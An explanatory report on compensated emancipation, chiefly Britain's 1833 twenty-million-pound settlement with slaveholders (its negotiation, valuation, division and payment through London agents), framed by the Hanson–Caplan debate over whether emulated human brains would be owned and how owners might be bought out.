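# Compensated Emancipation and the Buying Out of Owners of Emulated Workers

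## What compensated emancipation is, and how an emulated worker could be owned

Compensated emancipation is the abolition of slavery by law, with payment to the owners in cash, in further unpaid labour, or in both. The freed people got nothing for their years of work. Britain made the largest such settlement in 1833, when Parliament voted twenty million pounds for slaveholders in the colonies. France, Denmark and the Netherlands paid their slaveholders over the next thirty years, and the United States did so once, in Washington, D.C.

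A government might one day face a similar choice over workers who do not yet exist. An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. If firms or individuals came to own ems, anyone who wanted to free them would have to decide whether to pay the owners, how much, and with whose money. In this report, a buyout is any scheme that ends ownership of workers, whether enslaved people or emulations, by paying the owners.

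### Paying to end slavery

Compensated emancipation is easy to confuse with manumission and redemption, which can also involve payment. In manumission, an owner frees a particular person by deed or will, for a price or for nothing, and slavery continues as before. Redemption means buying the freedom of particular slaves while slavery remains legal or unpunished. Catholic friars bought the freedom of Christian captives in North Africa for centuries, and Western charities bought the freedom of slaves in Sudan in the 1990s. Critics objected that the charities' money gave raiders a reason to take more captives.

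The family of Gabriel Coakley, a leader of Washington's Black Catholics, went through both redemption and compensated emancipation. Coakley had bought his wife and children out of slavery, which legally made him their owner. When Congress abolished slavery in the District of Columbia in 1862 and offered to pay loyal slaveholders, he filed a claim as a slaveholder. He valued eight people at $3,300, and the government paid him $1,489.20.

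A free-womb law frees only children born after a set date, usually after years of service to the mother's owner. Under Brazil's law of 1871, the owner kept the child until the age of eight, and could then take a fixed payment from the state or use the child's labour until the age of twenty-one. Most owners chose the labour. These laws cost a treasury very little, because owners keep everyone already enslaved and are compensated for freeing the children with the children's first years of work.

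Uncompensated abolition ends slavery without paying the owners. Haiti fits none of these categories neatly. Its people freed themselves by revolution. Two decades later, in 1825, their government agreed to pay the former colonists in return for French recognition, and it raised the money by taxing the freed people.

| Case | Date of abolition | Payment to owners | People freed (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
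| Britain (most colonies) | 1833 Act, in force 1834 | £20 million, plus apprenticeship | 800,000 |
| France (colonies) | 1848 | Cash and government bonds, under a law of 1849 | 250,000 |
| Denmark (West Indies) | 1848 | Cash, voted in 1853 | 20,000 |
| District of Columbia | 1862 | Cash, about $300 a head on average | 3,100 |
| Netherlands (colonies) | 1863 | Cash per head; in Suriname also ten years of compulsory contract labour | 45,000 |
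| Confederate states | 1863–1865 | None | 3.5 million |
| Brazil | 1888 | None | 700,000 |

Apprenticeship, in the British row, was the compulsory, mostly unpaid labour that the 1833 Act required of freed people for a term of years. It counts as payment because the owners received work in place of money. Governments were still paying owners in the twentieth century. Qatar's government had paid for 660 people by May 1952, at an average of 1,500 rupees each, and Saudi Arabia paid about $2,000 per person for some 1,700 people after its abolition decree of 1962.

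The paid cases in the table freed about 1.1 million people in total, roughly a quarter as many as the two unpaid ones. In each paid case, slavery ended in colonies or a small federal district, away from where most of the paying country's voters lived. In Brazil and the American South, the slaveholders belonged to the country's own ruling class, and slavery ended without payment, in the South through war.

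Slave wealth is the total market value of enslaved people, counted as their owners' capital. It comes from the surplus the owner keeps, which is the market wage for a worker's labour minus the cost of the worker's subsistence. An owner's reservation price is the lowest payment he would willingly accept to give up ownership. A government that can compel owners need not pay that much, and most governments that compensated owners paid less than the slaves' market value.

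### Emulated workers

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, whatever goes on inside it, and an emulation if it produces those outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters a lot to an employer, because an emulation of a good engineer would bring the engineer's training and judgement to problems the engineer had never written about.

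Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Work on human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and the largest piece mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre. In September, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest complete map by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). It covers the 166,000 or so neurons of a male fruit fly, and they write that modelling the 86 billion in a human brain "remains out of reach". Even the fly map is only a wiring diagram so far. It gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and delay, as the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

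If emulations did arrive, their owners could do three things with them that no slaveholder could do with a slave. The first is copying. A slaveholder who wanted more workers had to buy them or wait for children to grow up, and Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that through most of history interest rates were too high to make raising children profitable. Copying an emulation means duplicating a file, and the copy has all the original's skills from the start.

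Pausing means halting the program, storing its state and starting it again later. A paused emulation does no work and needs only storage, and no time passes from its own point of view. Speeding up means running the same program on faster hardware. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so an emulation running at ten times human speed would live through ten working days in one calendar day. Ten copies running side by side at human speed would do the same amount of work, but none would have the others' experience. An emulation's running cost is the cost of the hardware, power and upkeep needed to keep it working for a given period. It takes the place of the cost of a slave's subsistence when calculating the surplus.

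*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most detailed picture of an economy built this way. Hanson expects most emulated workers, or ems, to run much faster than humans and to reproduce as exact copies, often as whole teams at once. Most would be temporary copies that do one short task before deletion. When British officials counted the slaves on an estate, the count would still be roughly right a month later, but an owner's ems could go from a thousand working copies to one stored file in a day.

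### Whether anyone would own them

An owned emulation is one whose running, copying, labour and earnings someone else legally controls. This could happen without any legislature intending it, because an emulation is data on a machine, and the law already lets people own machines and restrict the use of data. Unless lawmakers treat the emulation as a person, whoever holds the file and the hardware controls the worker. The worker would struggle to escape because it would need another computer to run on, but others could easily steal it. Bostrom and Shulman remark that pirating such software could amount to kidnapping.

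Ownership also comes in degrees. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which owners have combined in different ways. On plantations and in mines, the owner held all three and used pain to force particular actions. Skilled and domestic slaves often decided the details of their work and kept part of what they earned. Some slaves in southern cities paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of income and otherwise ran their own lives. Owners also sold the rights back to slaves or their friends, which is redemption as defined above.

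In 2016 Hanson and a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, argued at length about whether emulations would end up as property. Caplan wrote that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He argued that human empathy evolved to help humans cooperate, extends weakly to other mammals and would hardly reach a machine, so the law would not protect ems. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he said people would treat ems worse than animals, more like characters in a videogame. In his view, people would also decide at the start which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier they would make both choices out of self-interest.

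Caplan thinks a master's only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is not knowing what the worker can do. A slave who reveals great ability can expect a higher quota, so he hides it, and the master has to offer rewards and some freedom to draw it out. Copying emulated workers would remove that protection. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, record the results, and hold every other copy to that standard under threat of pain.

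Owners could also select whom to copy. *The Age of Em* predicts that a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would supply most of the copies, and Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib (2016), asked why owners would not pick the most "robot-like" people. Workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel. Bostrom and Shulman, who do not share Caplan's outlook, worry about a version of this that needs no force, in which one unusually compliant person agrees to be copied, employers want more of that compliance, and the copies grow into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consented.

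Caplan does not regard any of this as a disaster, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that sufficiently faithful emulations of humans would be conscious. Whether emulations are conscious makes no difference to whether people would own them, but the case for freeing them largely depends on it.

Hanson replied, in a passage that Caplan reproduced on Econlib (2016), that he had never claimed ems would be free, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be slaves. His main reason is that threats of pain seem to help with routine physical labour, while most jobs in an em economy would be complex and would depend on the worker's attention, creativity and goodwill. Caplan answered that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and he pointed to Soviet nuclear scientists, who did first-rate work under Stalin. However, Hanson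 reports in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan conceded that the productivity of Soviet and Nazi slaves was normally low.

Hanson also looked for a market premium on docility and did not find one. Personality research groups docility with traits that mostly go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs. In his survey of slave prices in the American South, he found no data on docility, but he did find that buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which is surely related to docility.

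Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, and they would be unlikely to agree if they expected to wake up as property. This argument is good for the first generation but weak for later ones, as Hanson partly admits. If slavery were legal and one productive em became a slave, copies of that em could staff a whole slave sector. Poverty drove many people in the past to sell themselves, but it might do less harm among ems, because an em that cannot pay its way can run more slowly and stay free.

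Hanson's historical evidence is mixed. He notes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about a tenth of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The southern figure is too low, since slaves were about a third of the population of the slave states at the 1860 census. In Jamaica before 1834 they were around four-fifths. An economy can run mostly on slaves where the work suits close control, so how common slavery would be among emulated workers depends a good deal on whether copying would allow close control of skilled work too. Caplan's trial of a few dozen copies would set a standard for any task whose output the owner can measure, but would help much less with jobs where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. An owner might not need threats for those jobs, though, if he could save a copy of a worker on a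 good morning and start from that copy for each new task.

Neither economist has evidence that could settle this. Gizmodo also quotes Hanson as saying that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence, but that concerns what an owned emulation would be worth more than whether anyone would own one. Suppose, then, that many emulations are at work, other people own and control them, and a government wants to free them.

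Like Britain's buyout of slaveholders, a buyout of the owners of emulated workers would need a bargain with the owners, a valuation, a way to borrow the money, a division of the cost, the owners' consent or a way to proceed without it, and an answer to the objection that slaveholders deserve no compensation. It would also need a ban on making new owned copies, because emulated workers can be copied.

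## How Britain's government and slaveholders settled on twenty million pounds

Britain's government and its slaveholders agreed on the sum in four weeks. On 14 May 1833 Edward Stanley, the new Colonial Secretary, offered the owners a loan of fifteen million pounds. On 11 June the House of Commons voted them a gift of twenty million. As the bill went through Parliament that summer, the owners lost half of the twelve years of unpaid labour that Stanley had first promised them. The bill became law on 28 August.

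### Who was bargaining

Stanley took over the Colonial Office after a decade in which London had asked the colonies to reform slavery and got almost nowhere. Some colonies, such as Trinidad and Demerara, took orders directly from the Crown, but Jamaica, Barbados and others had their own assemblies, which the planters controlled. In 1824 the government asked these assemblies to appoint protectors of slaves, end Sunday labour and let slaves buy their freedom without the owner's agreement. Every assembly refused. Two years later the government sent them eight draft bills, and Stanley told the Commons that no assembly had passed any of them. In his speech of 14 May, recorded in Hansard, he spent more time on these refusals than on the plan itself, to show that Parliament now had to act. He held that Parliament could overrule the assemblies on anything except internal taxation, a power it had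 given up in 1778. If talks with the owners failed, the government could therefore legislate without their agreement.

Stanley negotiated with the West India interest, which consisted of planters, many of them living in Britain, and the merchants who shipped their sugar and lent them money. If the talks failed, the merchants could stop sending ships and supplies, and the colonial assemblies could refuse to pass the local laws that abolition would need. Jamaica's Assembly also sent deputies to London. Hansard records that Sir Richard Vyvyan, an MP who sided with the colonists, read their instructions to the Commons on 30 May. If the deputies found that the British public wanted emancipation, they were not to resist, because resistance was "sure to be unavailing". They were to demand full compensation, at the value slaves had before the agitation against slavery began, and to protest against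 any interference by Parliament in Jamaica's internal affairs.

Thomas Fowell Buxton led the abolitionists in the Commons, who had the public behind them. Daniel O'Connell, the Irish leader, told the House that petitions against slavery had collected 1.2 million signatures and probably more, according to Hansard. Baker writes in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, for the History of Parliament, that voters had elected over 200 candidates pledged to immediate abolition. If the government's plan was too generous to the owners, Buxton could vote against it and go back to campaigning in the country. But many of his allies would not vote against a government that was at last ending slavery. When O'Connell moved that apprentices should work for wages, 42 members voted for the motion and 324 against.

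The roughly 800,000 enslaved people took no part in the negotiations. But about 60,000 of them had joined the rising in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and fear of another shaped every party's arguments. Buxton said that Jamaica was on the eve of an insurrection that only abolition would prevent, while the owners' supporters said that sudden abolition would cause one.

### How the offer changed

| Date (1833) | Money for the owners | Apprenticeship |
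| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May | £15 million loan, with the apprentices expected to help repay it | Twelve years |
| 30 May | £15 million loan, with the British public paying the interest | Twelve years, with apprentices keeping all their wages |
| 10–11 June | £20 million gift | Length left open |
| 28 August (the Act) | £20 million gift | Six years for field workers, four for others |

Stanley based his first offer on the planters' profits. In their own returns to the Board of Trade, the planters reported a yearly net profit of £1.2 million on sugar. He added between £250,000 and £300,000 for rum and coffee, took the total as £1.5 million, and offered ten times that sum.

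In return, slavery would end at once in law, and children under six would be free. Everyone else would become an apprentice for twelve years, owing the former owner three-quarters of a ten-hour day in exchange for food, clothing and lodging. The apprentice could sell the remaining quarter, and Stanley proposed basing its value on a price that the owner set for each worker. An apprentice who gave the owner all of his spare time would earn a twelfth of that price every year, and could save enough in twelve years to buy the rest of his freedom. Stanley thought owners would value their workers honestly, because one who set the price too high would have to pay high wages, and one who set it too low would make it easy for the worker to leave early.

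Stanley said that the planters could not justly be made to repay the loan. That left British taxpayers or the apprentices, and he favoured taking at least part of the money from the apprentices' wages. Under his plan, an apprentice might have helped to repay his owner's loan while also saving to buy his freedom from that owner.

Neither side liked the plan. Viscount Howick, who had just resigned as Stanley's junior minister over it, said that apprenticeship kept the whole principle of slavery, since a man would still work for someone else under threat of punishment. On 30 May Stanley gave up charging the apprentices. They would keep everything they earned in their own time, and the price of early freedom would fall as the twelve years ran down. The public would pay the interest on the loan, £600,000 a year, through a higher duty on sugar. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that Buxton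 now supported the plan and that the West India body still opposed it. The paper also doubted that anyone in England expected the fifteen million to be repaid. To lend the money properly, the government would have needed land as security, but of about 5,000 white people in Barbados, some 3,500 owned only a slave or two.

The change of 30 May had won over the abolitionists, at least for a while, and on 10 June Stanley made another to win over the owners. Hansard's record of that sitting, *HC Deb 10 June 1833 vol 18 cc515-53*, gives a new calculation based on the value of the slaves. At £40 a head, which Stanley called a low estimate, the slaves in all the colonies were worth about £30 million. The plan took a quarter of their labour from the owners immediately and all of it after twelve years. Stanley put the loss at nearly £15 million, so £15 million would now have to be a gift.

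He did not show how he got from thirty million to fifteen, but it is possible to check the figure roughly. Suppose a slave brings in a steady income, and that each future year's income counts for 10 per cent less than the year before, to allow for interest and for deaths. The loss is then a quarter of the income for twelve years and all of it afterwards:

0.25 × (1 − 1/1.1¹²) + 1/1.1¹² ≈ 0.49

That is about half of the slave's value, as Stanley said. The true loss would be somewhat higher because, as Stanley himself pointed out the next day, the owner still had to feed and clothe all his slaves. If the state takes one of an owner's four slaves, he has three to feed, but if it takes a quarter of each one's time, he still has four.

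Stanley then told the House he was asking for more than fifteen million because everyone connected with West Indian property had told him that fifteen was not enough, and that if Parliament voted it they would not help to keep the colonies' trade going. For twenty million they promised their full support and whatever influence they had with the assemblies. He admitted that twenty million might be more than the owners would lose, but a difference of five pounds in the average value of a slave would change the total by three or four million, so nobody could calculate the loss precisely.

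*HC Deb 11 June 1833 vol 18 cc573-98* reports a debate in which some members thought twenty million too much and others too little. Charles Buller thought four or five million would be enough if slaves bought their freedom in instalments, as they could in Spanish colonies. George Pryme arrived at about seventeen million. Viscount Sandon wanted twenty-five million because he expected the owners to lose a quarter of exports worth ten million a year and get back only a million a year in interest. Stanley said the owners had first claimed forty-four million. Major Beauclerk suggested waiting a year or so to see what the planters actually lost and then paying that, even if it came to more than twenty million. Stanley had already rejected this because he thought owners and their creditors would have no confidence in the experiment unless they knew the sum beforehand.

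The House refused to cut the sum to fifteen million by 304 votes to 56, and then approved twenty million by 286 to 77.

The vote fixed the money but left the length of the apprenticeship open. To get his resolution through, Stanley had assured the House on 10 June that voting for it did not commit anyone to twelve years. The owners had therefore agreed to a price while one of the most valuable parts of the package was still undecided. Buxton's side took advantage of this, and in late July his motion to shorten the apprenticeship failed by only seven votes. Stanley then gave way. The final Act set six years for field workers and four for the rest, and left the twenty million pounds unchanged.

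By the same rough calculation, a six-year term raises the owners' loss from about half of the slaves' value to about two-thirds, or £20 million. This suggests that the shorter term cost the owners about as much as they had gained when the offer rose from £15 million to £20 million. It is not evidence that £20 million was the right price, because the 10 per cent rate used here happens to fit Stanley's first figure.

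### Why the government paid for consent

Stanley had no doubt about Parliament's power to abolish slavery, and most of the Commons agreed. He worried about what would happen afterwards in eighteen colonies thousands of miles away.

Parliament could outlaw slavery in a sentence, but an apprenticeship needed detailed local rules about hours, food, police, punishment and the plots where slaves grew their own provisions. Lord Althorp, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued that the Commons could not write rules in London to suit each colony. The local officials who would enforce the rules were mostly slaveholders, and they had already complied with earlier reforms in name only. When the government asked for an independent protector of slaves, some colonies instead set up councils of protection made up of slaveholders. In Jamaica, a slave could complain of an unjust flogging to two magistrates,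 but they owned slaves themselves and could have him flogged again if they did not believe him.

The government proposed to send out magistrates whom London would appoint and pay, rather than rely on goodwill alone. But O'Connell pointed out that they would be few compared with the roughly 325,000 slaves in Jamaica.

Trade was the other worry. The colonies lived on credit and supplies from British merchants, and the owners had threatened to withhold both. Joseph Marryat, an MP with West Indian connections, warned that the whole plan would fail if the merchants refused to charter ships and send the usual goods. Stanley said that five million pounds a year of revenue and 250,000 tons of shipping depended on this trade. John Smith, who had been a London banker for forty years, thought that forcing abolition on unwilling owners would cost enough revenue to shake the national credit.

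Nobody in the government wanted to send troops against the planters. In 1824 George Canning, then Foreign Secretary, had said that Parliament could deal with Jamaica by force, trade restrictions or persuasion, and should try persuasion first. By 1833 persuasion had failed, and Vyvyan reminded the House how force had turned out in America. The Jamaican Assembly denied that Parliament had any right to make laws for the island's internal affairs, and a paper there said that colonists were bound to resist any such law. Jamaica was unlikely to win independence, since its white population was small and relied on British troops for protection from the slaves. But a revolt by either group would still have cost Britain a good deal, and Stanley used that cost to argue for paying more.

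Some members thought it wrong to buy the owners' co-operation at all. John Jervis said a government that spent five million pounds in this way might as well go back to the rotten boroughs, the parliamentary seats that had hardly any voters and that rich men controlled before 1832. Stanley replied that people often paid for the goodwill of a business when they bought its premises, and that the owners' co-operation would be worth two, three or even five million.

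In return for the money, the planters and merchants in London could promise him their influence, but they could not vote in the Jamaican Assembly. So although the Commons voted the whole sum in June 1833, ministers promised that owners would get nothing until their colony had passed the laws that put the Act into effect. Jamaica's Assembly would not discuss emancipation until Parliament had provided compensation, and the government would not pay until slavery had ended. Voting the money but holding it back meant that neither side had to trust the other very far.

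Buxton wanted to go further and keep back half the money until the apprenticeships ended. He hoped this would give owners a reason to end them early and to treat the apprentices as future employees in the meantime. Howick supported him, arguing that the planters gained so much from apprenticeship that they would otherwise try to prolong it. Frankland Lewis had also given a reason to hold money back the night before, when he warned that a planter who received £20,000 for an estate worth £40,000 might take the cash and leave. Althorp objected that the House had just accepted the apprenticeship as necessary preparation for freedom, so it made no sense to pay the owners to cut it short. Buxton lost by 277 votes to 142. He had a point, though, because once the owners had their money, the government had much less hold over how they treated the apprentices.

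### Why the owners sold

The owners had been preparing to sell for a decade. History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* reports that the Society of West India Planters and Merchants was resigned to the end of slavery by the mid-1820s. In 1823 the society resolved that owners had a claim to compensation whatever right the slave might have to freedom, and it mentioned the widows, annuitants and mortgagees who also depended on the property. After that, the owners mainly tried to delay emancipation and raise the price.

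Sugar was a poor business by 1833. Stanley said that West Indian sugar exports had grown from 1.4 million hundredweight in 1803 to nearly 3.8 million in 1831, about a million more than Britain consumed. Britain's tariffs kept out foreign sugar, but this no longer helped the planters much, because they had to sell the surplus abroad and the price there set the price at home. Estate prices had fallen much further than profits. Stanley described an estate that made £1,400 a year. It had once sold for £10,000, but in 1832 it sold for about one year's earnings. Buyers evidently expected either abolition without payment or a revolt. If many owners were in the same position, an offer of ten years' profits for half of their slaves' labour was very good.

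Many slaveholders also owed money. An Act of 1732 had let creditors claim land and slaves in the colonies, so London merchants held mortgages on both. Rigby Wason told the Commons that most estates were mortgaged for more than they were worth, and Joseph Pease predicted that all of the compensation would go to the mortgagees. These debts probably help explain why the West India body would not accept a loan. Another loan was little use to a merchant whose client already owed him more than the estate was worth, but a cash grant might get him repaid. Nick Draper's study of the compensation records, and the research project that grew out of it, are the best evidence of how important the British side of the business was. About half of the twenty million went to people living in Britain, according to History Workshop.

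But debt and low prices cannot explain why the owners settled in 1833. Stanley pointed out that the planters had complained of utter ruin as early as 1804, when the slave trade was still legal, and had gone on buying slaves and planting sugar. The politics had changed more recently. Baker gives much weight to the election of 1832, the first after the Reform Act abolished most of the rotten boroughs that had given planters their allies in the Commons. Vyvyan complained that boroughs such as Old Sarum and Gatton had in effect represented the colonies, and that Mr Irving, a leading West India merchant, had lost his seat. The Jamaican rising had also shown the owners that they might lose their property to the slaves themselves, as the French had in Haiti, and had given the abolitionists an argument for acting quickly.

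I think the fear of getting nothing mattered most, and the election and the rising made that fear realistic. The owners had heard members of the new House argue for giving them nothing. O'Connell proposed to free the slaves first and hear the planters' claims afterwards. Another member, Matthew Hill, said that slaves were not property and that he would pay the owners only as a kind of charity. At the Colonial Office, Howick had dismissed the owners' claims to compensation and drawn up his own plan, which he might have carried if Stanley had not replaced it. Owners who turned down twenty million in June 1833 could not be sure of a larger offer later, or of any offer at all.

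It is harder to say whether the owners would have taken less. Howick was sure they would have, and told the House that the West India interest could have been brought to accept a much smaller sum. Their rejection of fifteen million pounds is weak evidence against this, since they lost nothing by refusing while Stanley was still raising his offer. A Jamaican newspaper that reached London that June was willing to settle for a third of what it thought the slaves were worth, and was pleased that ministers had admitted the slaves were property at all. But it had heard talk of a loan of thirty million pounds, so the third it had in mind may well have been more than Parliament gave.

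## How the British payment was valued, divided and borrowed

Parliament fixed the total at twenty million pounds before anyone had valued the slaves, so the valuation determined only how the slaveholders shared the money. The Slave Compensation Commission in Whitehall carried out this work from 1834 to 1845.

### Sharing the money among nineteen colonies

Section 45 of the law, in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, lays down the method. For each colony, from Bermuda to Mauritius, the commissioners needed two numbers. They took the number of slaves from the latest returns to a registry in London. For the price, they averaged what slaves had sold for in that colony over the eight years to the end of 1830, leaving out any sale with a condition attached that might have affected the price. Multiplying the two gave the colony's assessed value, and each colony's owners received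 a share of the fund in proportion to it:

colony's payment = £20,000,000 × (slaves in the colony × average price there) ÷ total assessed value of all nineteen colonies

Dividing both sides by the number of slaves gives the payment for each person:

payment per person = average price there × (£20,000,000 ÷ total assessed value)

In July 1835 the commissioners calculated the total assessed value at about £45.3 million. The £20 million grant was about 44 per cent of that total, and the same ratio applied to every colony, so owners in each one received about 44 per cent of the average local price.

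| Colony | Slaves counted | Average price | Assessed value | Payment to owners | Payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jamaica | 311,700 | £44.76 | £13.95 million | £6.16 million | £19.77 |
| British Guiana | 84,900 | £114.57 | £9.73 million | £4.30 million | £50.60 |
| Barbados | 82,800 | £47.06 | £3.90 million | £1.72 million | £20.79 |
| Mauritius | 68,600 | £69.71 | £4.78 million | £2.11 million | £30.79 |

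The 84,900 slaves in British Guiana were valued at £114.57 each, or £9.73 million in all. This was 21.5 per cent of the total assessed value, so their owners received 21.5 per cent of the £20 million payment, or £4.3 million. Jamaica had almost four times as many slaves, but they were valued at £44.76 each and made up only 31 per cent of the total value, so their owners received £6.16 million.

According to *Britain's debt to slavery* (Draper, 2013), British Guiana had one in eight of the enslaved people in the British Caribbean, but its slave owners received over a quarter of the compensation paid there. Draper attributes the high prices of enslaved people in the colony to the productivity of its sugar and cotton estates. By then British law had largely stopped planters from moving enslaved people between colonies, so planters in Guiana could not lower prices by buying in Jamaica.

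If Parliament had paid the same amount for every slave, about £26 a head, Jamaica's owners would have received nearly £8 million and British Guiana's about £2.2 million. Barbados, where prices were also low, objected to the division. Hansard's *HC Deb 04 August 1834 vol 25 c919* records a petition from the colony's Council and Assembly, which complained that owners there would not recover their full loss. Thomas Spring Rice, who had replaced Stanley as Colonial Secretary, told the Commons that he entirely disagreed. Because the total was fixed, any extra money for Barbados would have come from owners in the other colonies.

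The eight years used for prices ended before the Jamaican rising and the election of 1832, when buyers had good reason to expect abolition. The choice of years mattered less than it seems, because the prices only helped to divide a fixed fund. If prices had been higher by the same proportion everywhere, each owner would have received the same payment.

The commissioners' valuation of £45.3 million makes the £20 million look less generous than it did when Stanley put the slaves' value at about £30 million, and it is close to the £44 million that the owners had first claimed. If owners who kept six years of apprenticeship lost about two-thirds of their slaves' value, the loss at the commissioners' prices was about £30 million, and the cash covered two-thirds of it. If slaves had already lost a third of their value by 1833, the cash covered the whole loss. Estate prices had fallen by much more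 than a third, although they also reflected the land, the buildings and the poor state of the sugar trade.

### Sharing a colony's money among its owners

Parliament left the commissioners to divide the money within each colony. Section 47 of the Act (also in the Irish Statute Book) required them to sort the slaves into classes and fix an average value for each class. Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation* lists three main classes: people who worked their owner's land, those who worked somebody else's, and everyone else, such as domestic servants. Two other categories covered children under six and people too old or ill to work. The Act freed the young children at once, but their owners could still claim compensation for them.

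The official form, printed in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, split the classes further, for example by separating head domestic servants from inferior ones. Two valuers had to swear that the classification was accurate.

An owner's award depended on how many slaves he had in each class. The commissioners multiplied each number by the average value for the class, added up the results, and gave him a share of the colony's money equal to his share of the total value of its slaves. An owner therefore gained nothing by insisting that one carpenter was worth £200, but he could gain by listing an ordinary servant as a head servant, which would have reduced the other owners' awards. The gap between what owners stated and the reality on their estates "may have been huge", according to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*.

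The awards closely followed the price of slaves in each colony. Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* gives John Beckles Hyndman's awards for his two plantations in British Guiana as £24,157 for 464 people and £17,386 for 327, or £52 and £53 per person. Lord Rolle, the largest claimant in the Bahamas, received £4,333 for 337 people, or £13 per person.

By 1838 the commissioners had made over 40,000 awards and settled 93 per cent of the money. Historians usually put the final number of awards at about 46,000. Many were tiny, but large owners received most of the money. Draper counts about 3,500 owners and mortgage holders in what is now Guyana, where about 350 absentees, nearly all in Britain, owned 70 per cent of the slaves.

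### From the slave register to the Bank of England

The Alves family, as owners, claimed compensation for 331 slaves on Rose Hall, an estate in British Guiana. At the colony's average payment, the claim was worth nearly £17,000. Barkly Davidson, a London merchant firm with a mortgage on the estate and its slaves, filed a counterclaim.

Each colony had registered its slaves every three years, and an owner could claim compensation only for people whose names were on the register. He filled in a form with the estate's name and his grounds for claiming, such as outright ownership, and numbered it to match the valuers' return. The papers then went to the commissioners in London, and anyone else with an interest in the same slaves could file a counterclaim.

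The commissioners had to decide between owners, mortgage holders, heirs and people with legacies or annuities charged on an estate. They mostly applied existing property law. Under the rules in The Gazette, for example, if a claimant died without a will before the award, the money passed to whoever would have inherited the slaves under that colony's law. Applying property law often favoured creditors. At Rose Hall, most of the money went to Barkly Davidson. The heir of Sir William Young, a former governor of Tobago who had owned five West Indian estates, pursued several claims and lost them all to mortgagees and others with earlier rights. Claimants also contested smaller sums. Discovering Bristol's *Compensation due on 40 slaves* shows that the Bristol merchant Charles Pinney filed a counterclaim in August 1835 for the money due on 40 slaves held by the planter Maria Huggins.

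While a dispute lasted, the Treasury could pay the money into court, where an official invested it in government bonds and the interest built up for whoever eventually won. Under the Act of August 1835, reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, nobody could claim against the government again once it had paid an award. A creditor who had lost out could only sue the person who had received the money, so mistakes about ownership could not cost the Treasury anything extra.

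*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the last stages of payment. The commissioners issued a certificate of award, and the Colonial Secretary approved it and passed it to the Treasury. The Treasury then sent a warrant to the National Debt Office at 19 Old Jewry. The claimant or his agent collected a payment certificate there and took it to the nearby Bank of England, where a clerk paid him. Each award earned interest at £3 7s 8d per cent a year from 1 August 1834, which reduced what owners lost through delay. The Treasury could take the running costs of the scheme out of the money set aside for that interest.

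The printed lists of awards can mislead because they include people who collected money on behalf of others. In 2006 the Church of England's Synod heard that Henry Phillpotts, a nineteenth-century Bishop of Exeter, had owned slaves along with his "business associates". Draper found that Phillpotts and the others had claimed the compensation as trustees and executors under the Earl of Dudley's will.

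### The agents who collected it

The government paid every award in London, which suited absentee owners but was awkward for planters and small slaveholders living in the colonies. Few could afford the voyage, so most signed a power of attorney that let a merchant or banker collect for them.

Anson and Bennett studied this trade through the Bank's own ledgers. With help from volunteers at the Bank, they transcribed the account that paid owners in Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. The account held £3.4 million in government stock and recorded more than 13,500 transactions, over 8,000 of them by ten account holders. Anson and Bennett found that most of the largest agents were partners in London banks and merchant houses that already did business with those colonies.

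The ledgers cover all five million pounds that the government paid in stock, including the Barbados and contested awards, in 18,930 transactions. Twenty-seven agents handled 13,743 of these, or 73 per cent, and collected nearly £3.6 million, about two-thirds of the value. Twenty-one of the 27 worked for owners in a single colony. Owners themselves collected only 1.2 per cent of the uncontested awards. Agents probably also collected most of the cash awards to other colonies, since they seem to have collected over 90 per cent of those for British Guiana.

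Agents made money in three ways. Some collected the award, took a commission and sent the rest to the owner. Some lent the owner the full amount in advance and charged interest until the Bank paid. Others bought the claim for less than it was worth, in cash or goods, and kept whatever the Bank paid. The biggest agents mostly lent or bought, because that let them sign up many owners quickly, but it required a lot of capital.

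Agents who collected awards for owners usually made a profit of between 2 and 10 per cent of the award. Thomas Du Buisson, a City merchant who collected for owners in Mauritius, normally charged 7 per cent, and made £582 on one award of £8,250 for 252 people. Henry Blyth, whose brother sat on the local compensation commission in Mauritius, collected 1,302 awards worth £336,898 and made about £25,000. Planters who could get to London could avoid the agent's fee by collecting in person. William Hinds Prescod, the largest slaveholder in Barbados, wrote to the commissioners that he wanted to collect his own money for this reason.

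Owners who sold their claims early could lose much more. In November 1835 the Lieutenant-Governor of British Guiana warned that merchants were taking advantage of the "ignorance and unfounded alarm" of poorer slaveholders to buy claims at enormous discounts. A claim on the British government was safe and earned interest, so a steep discount reflected the owner's need for cash, or his confusion, more than the risk.

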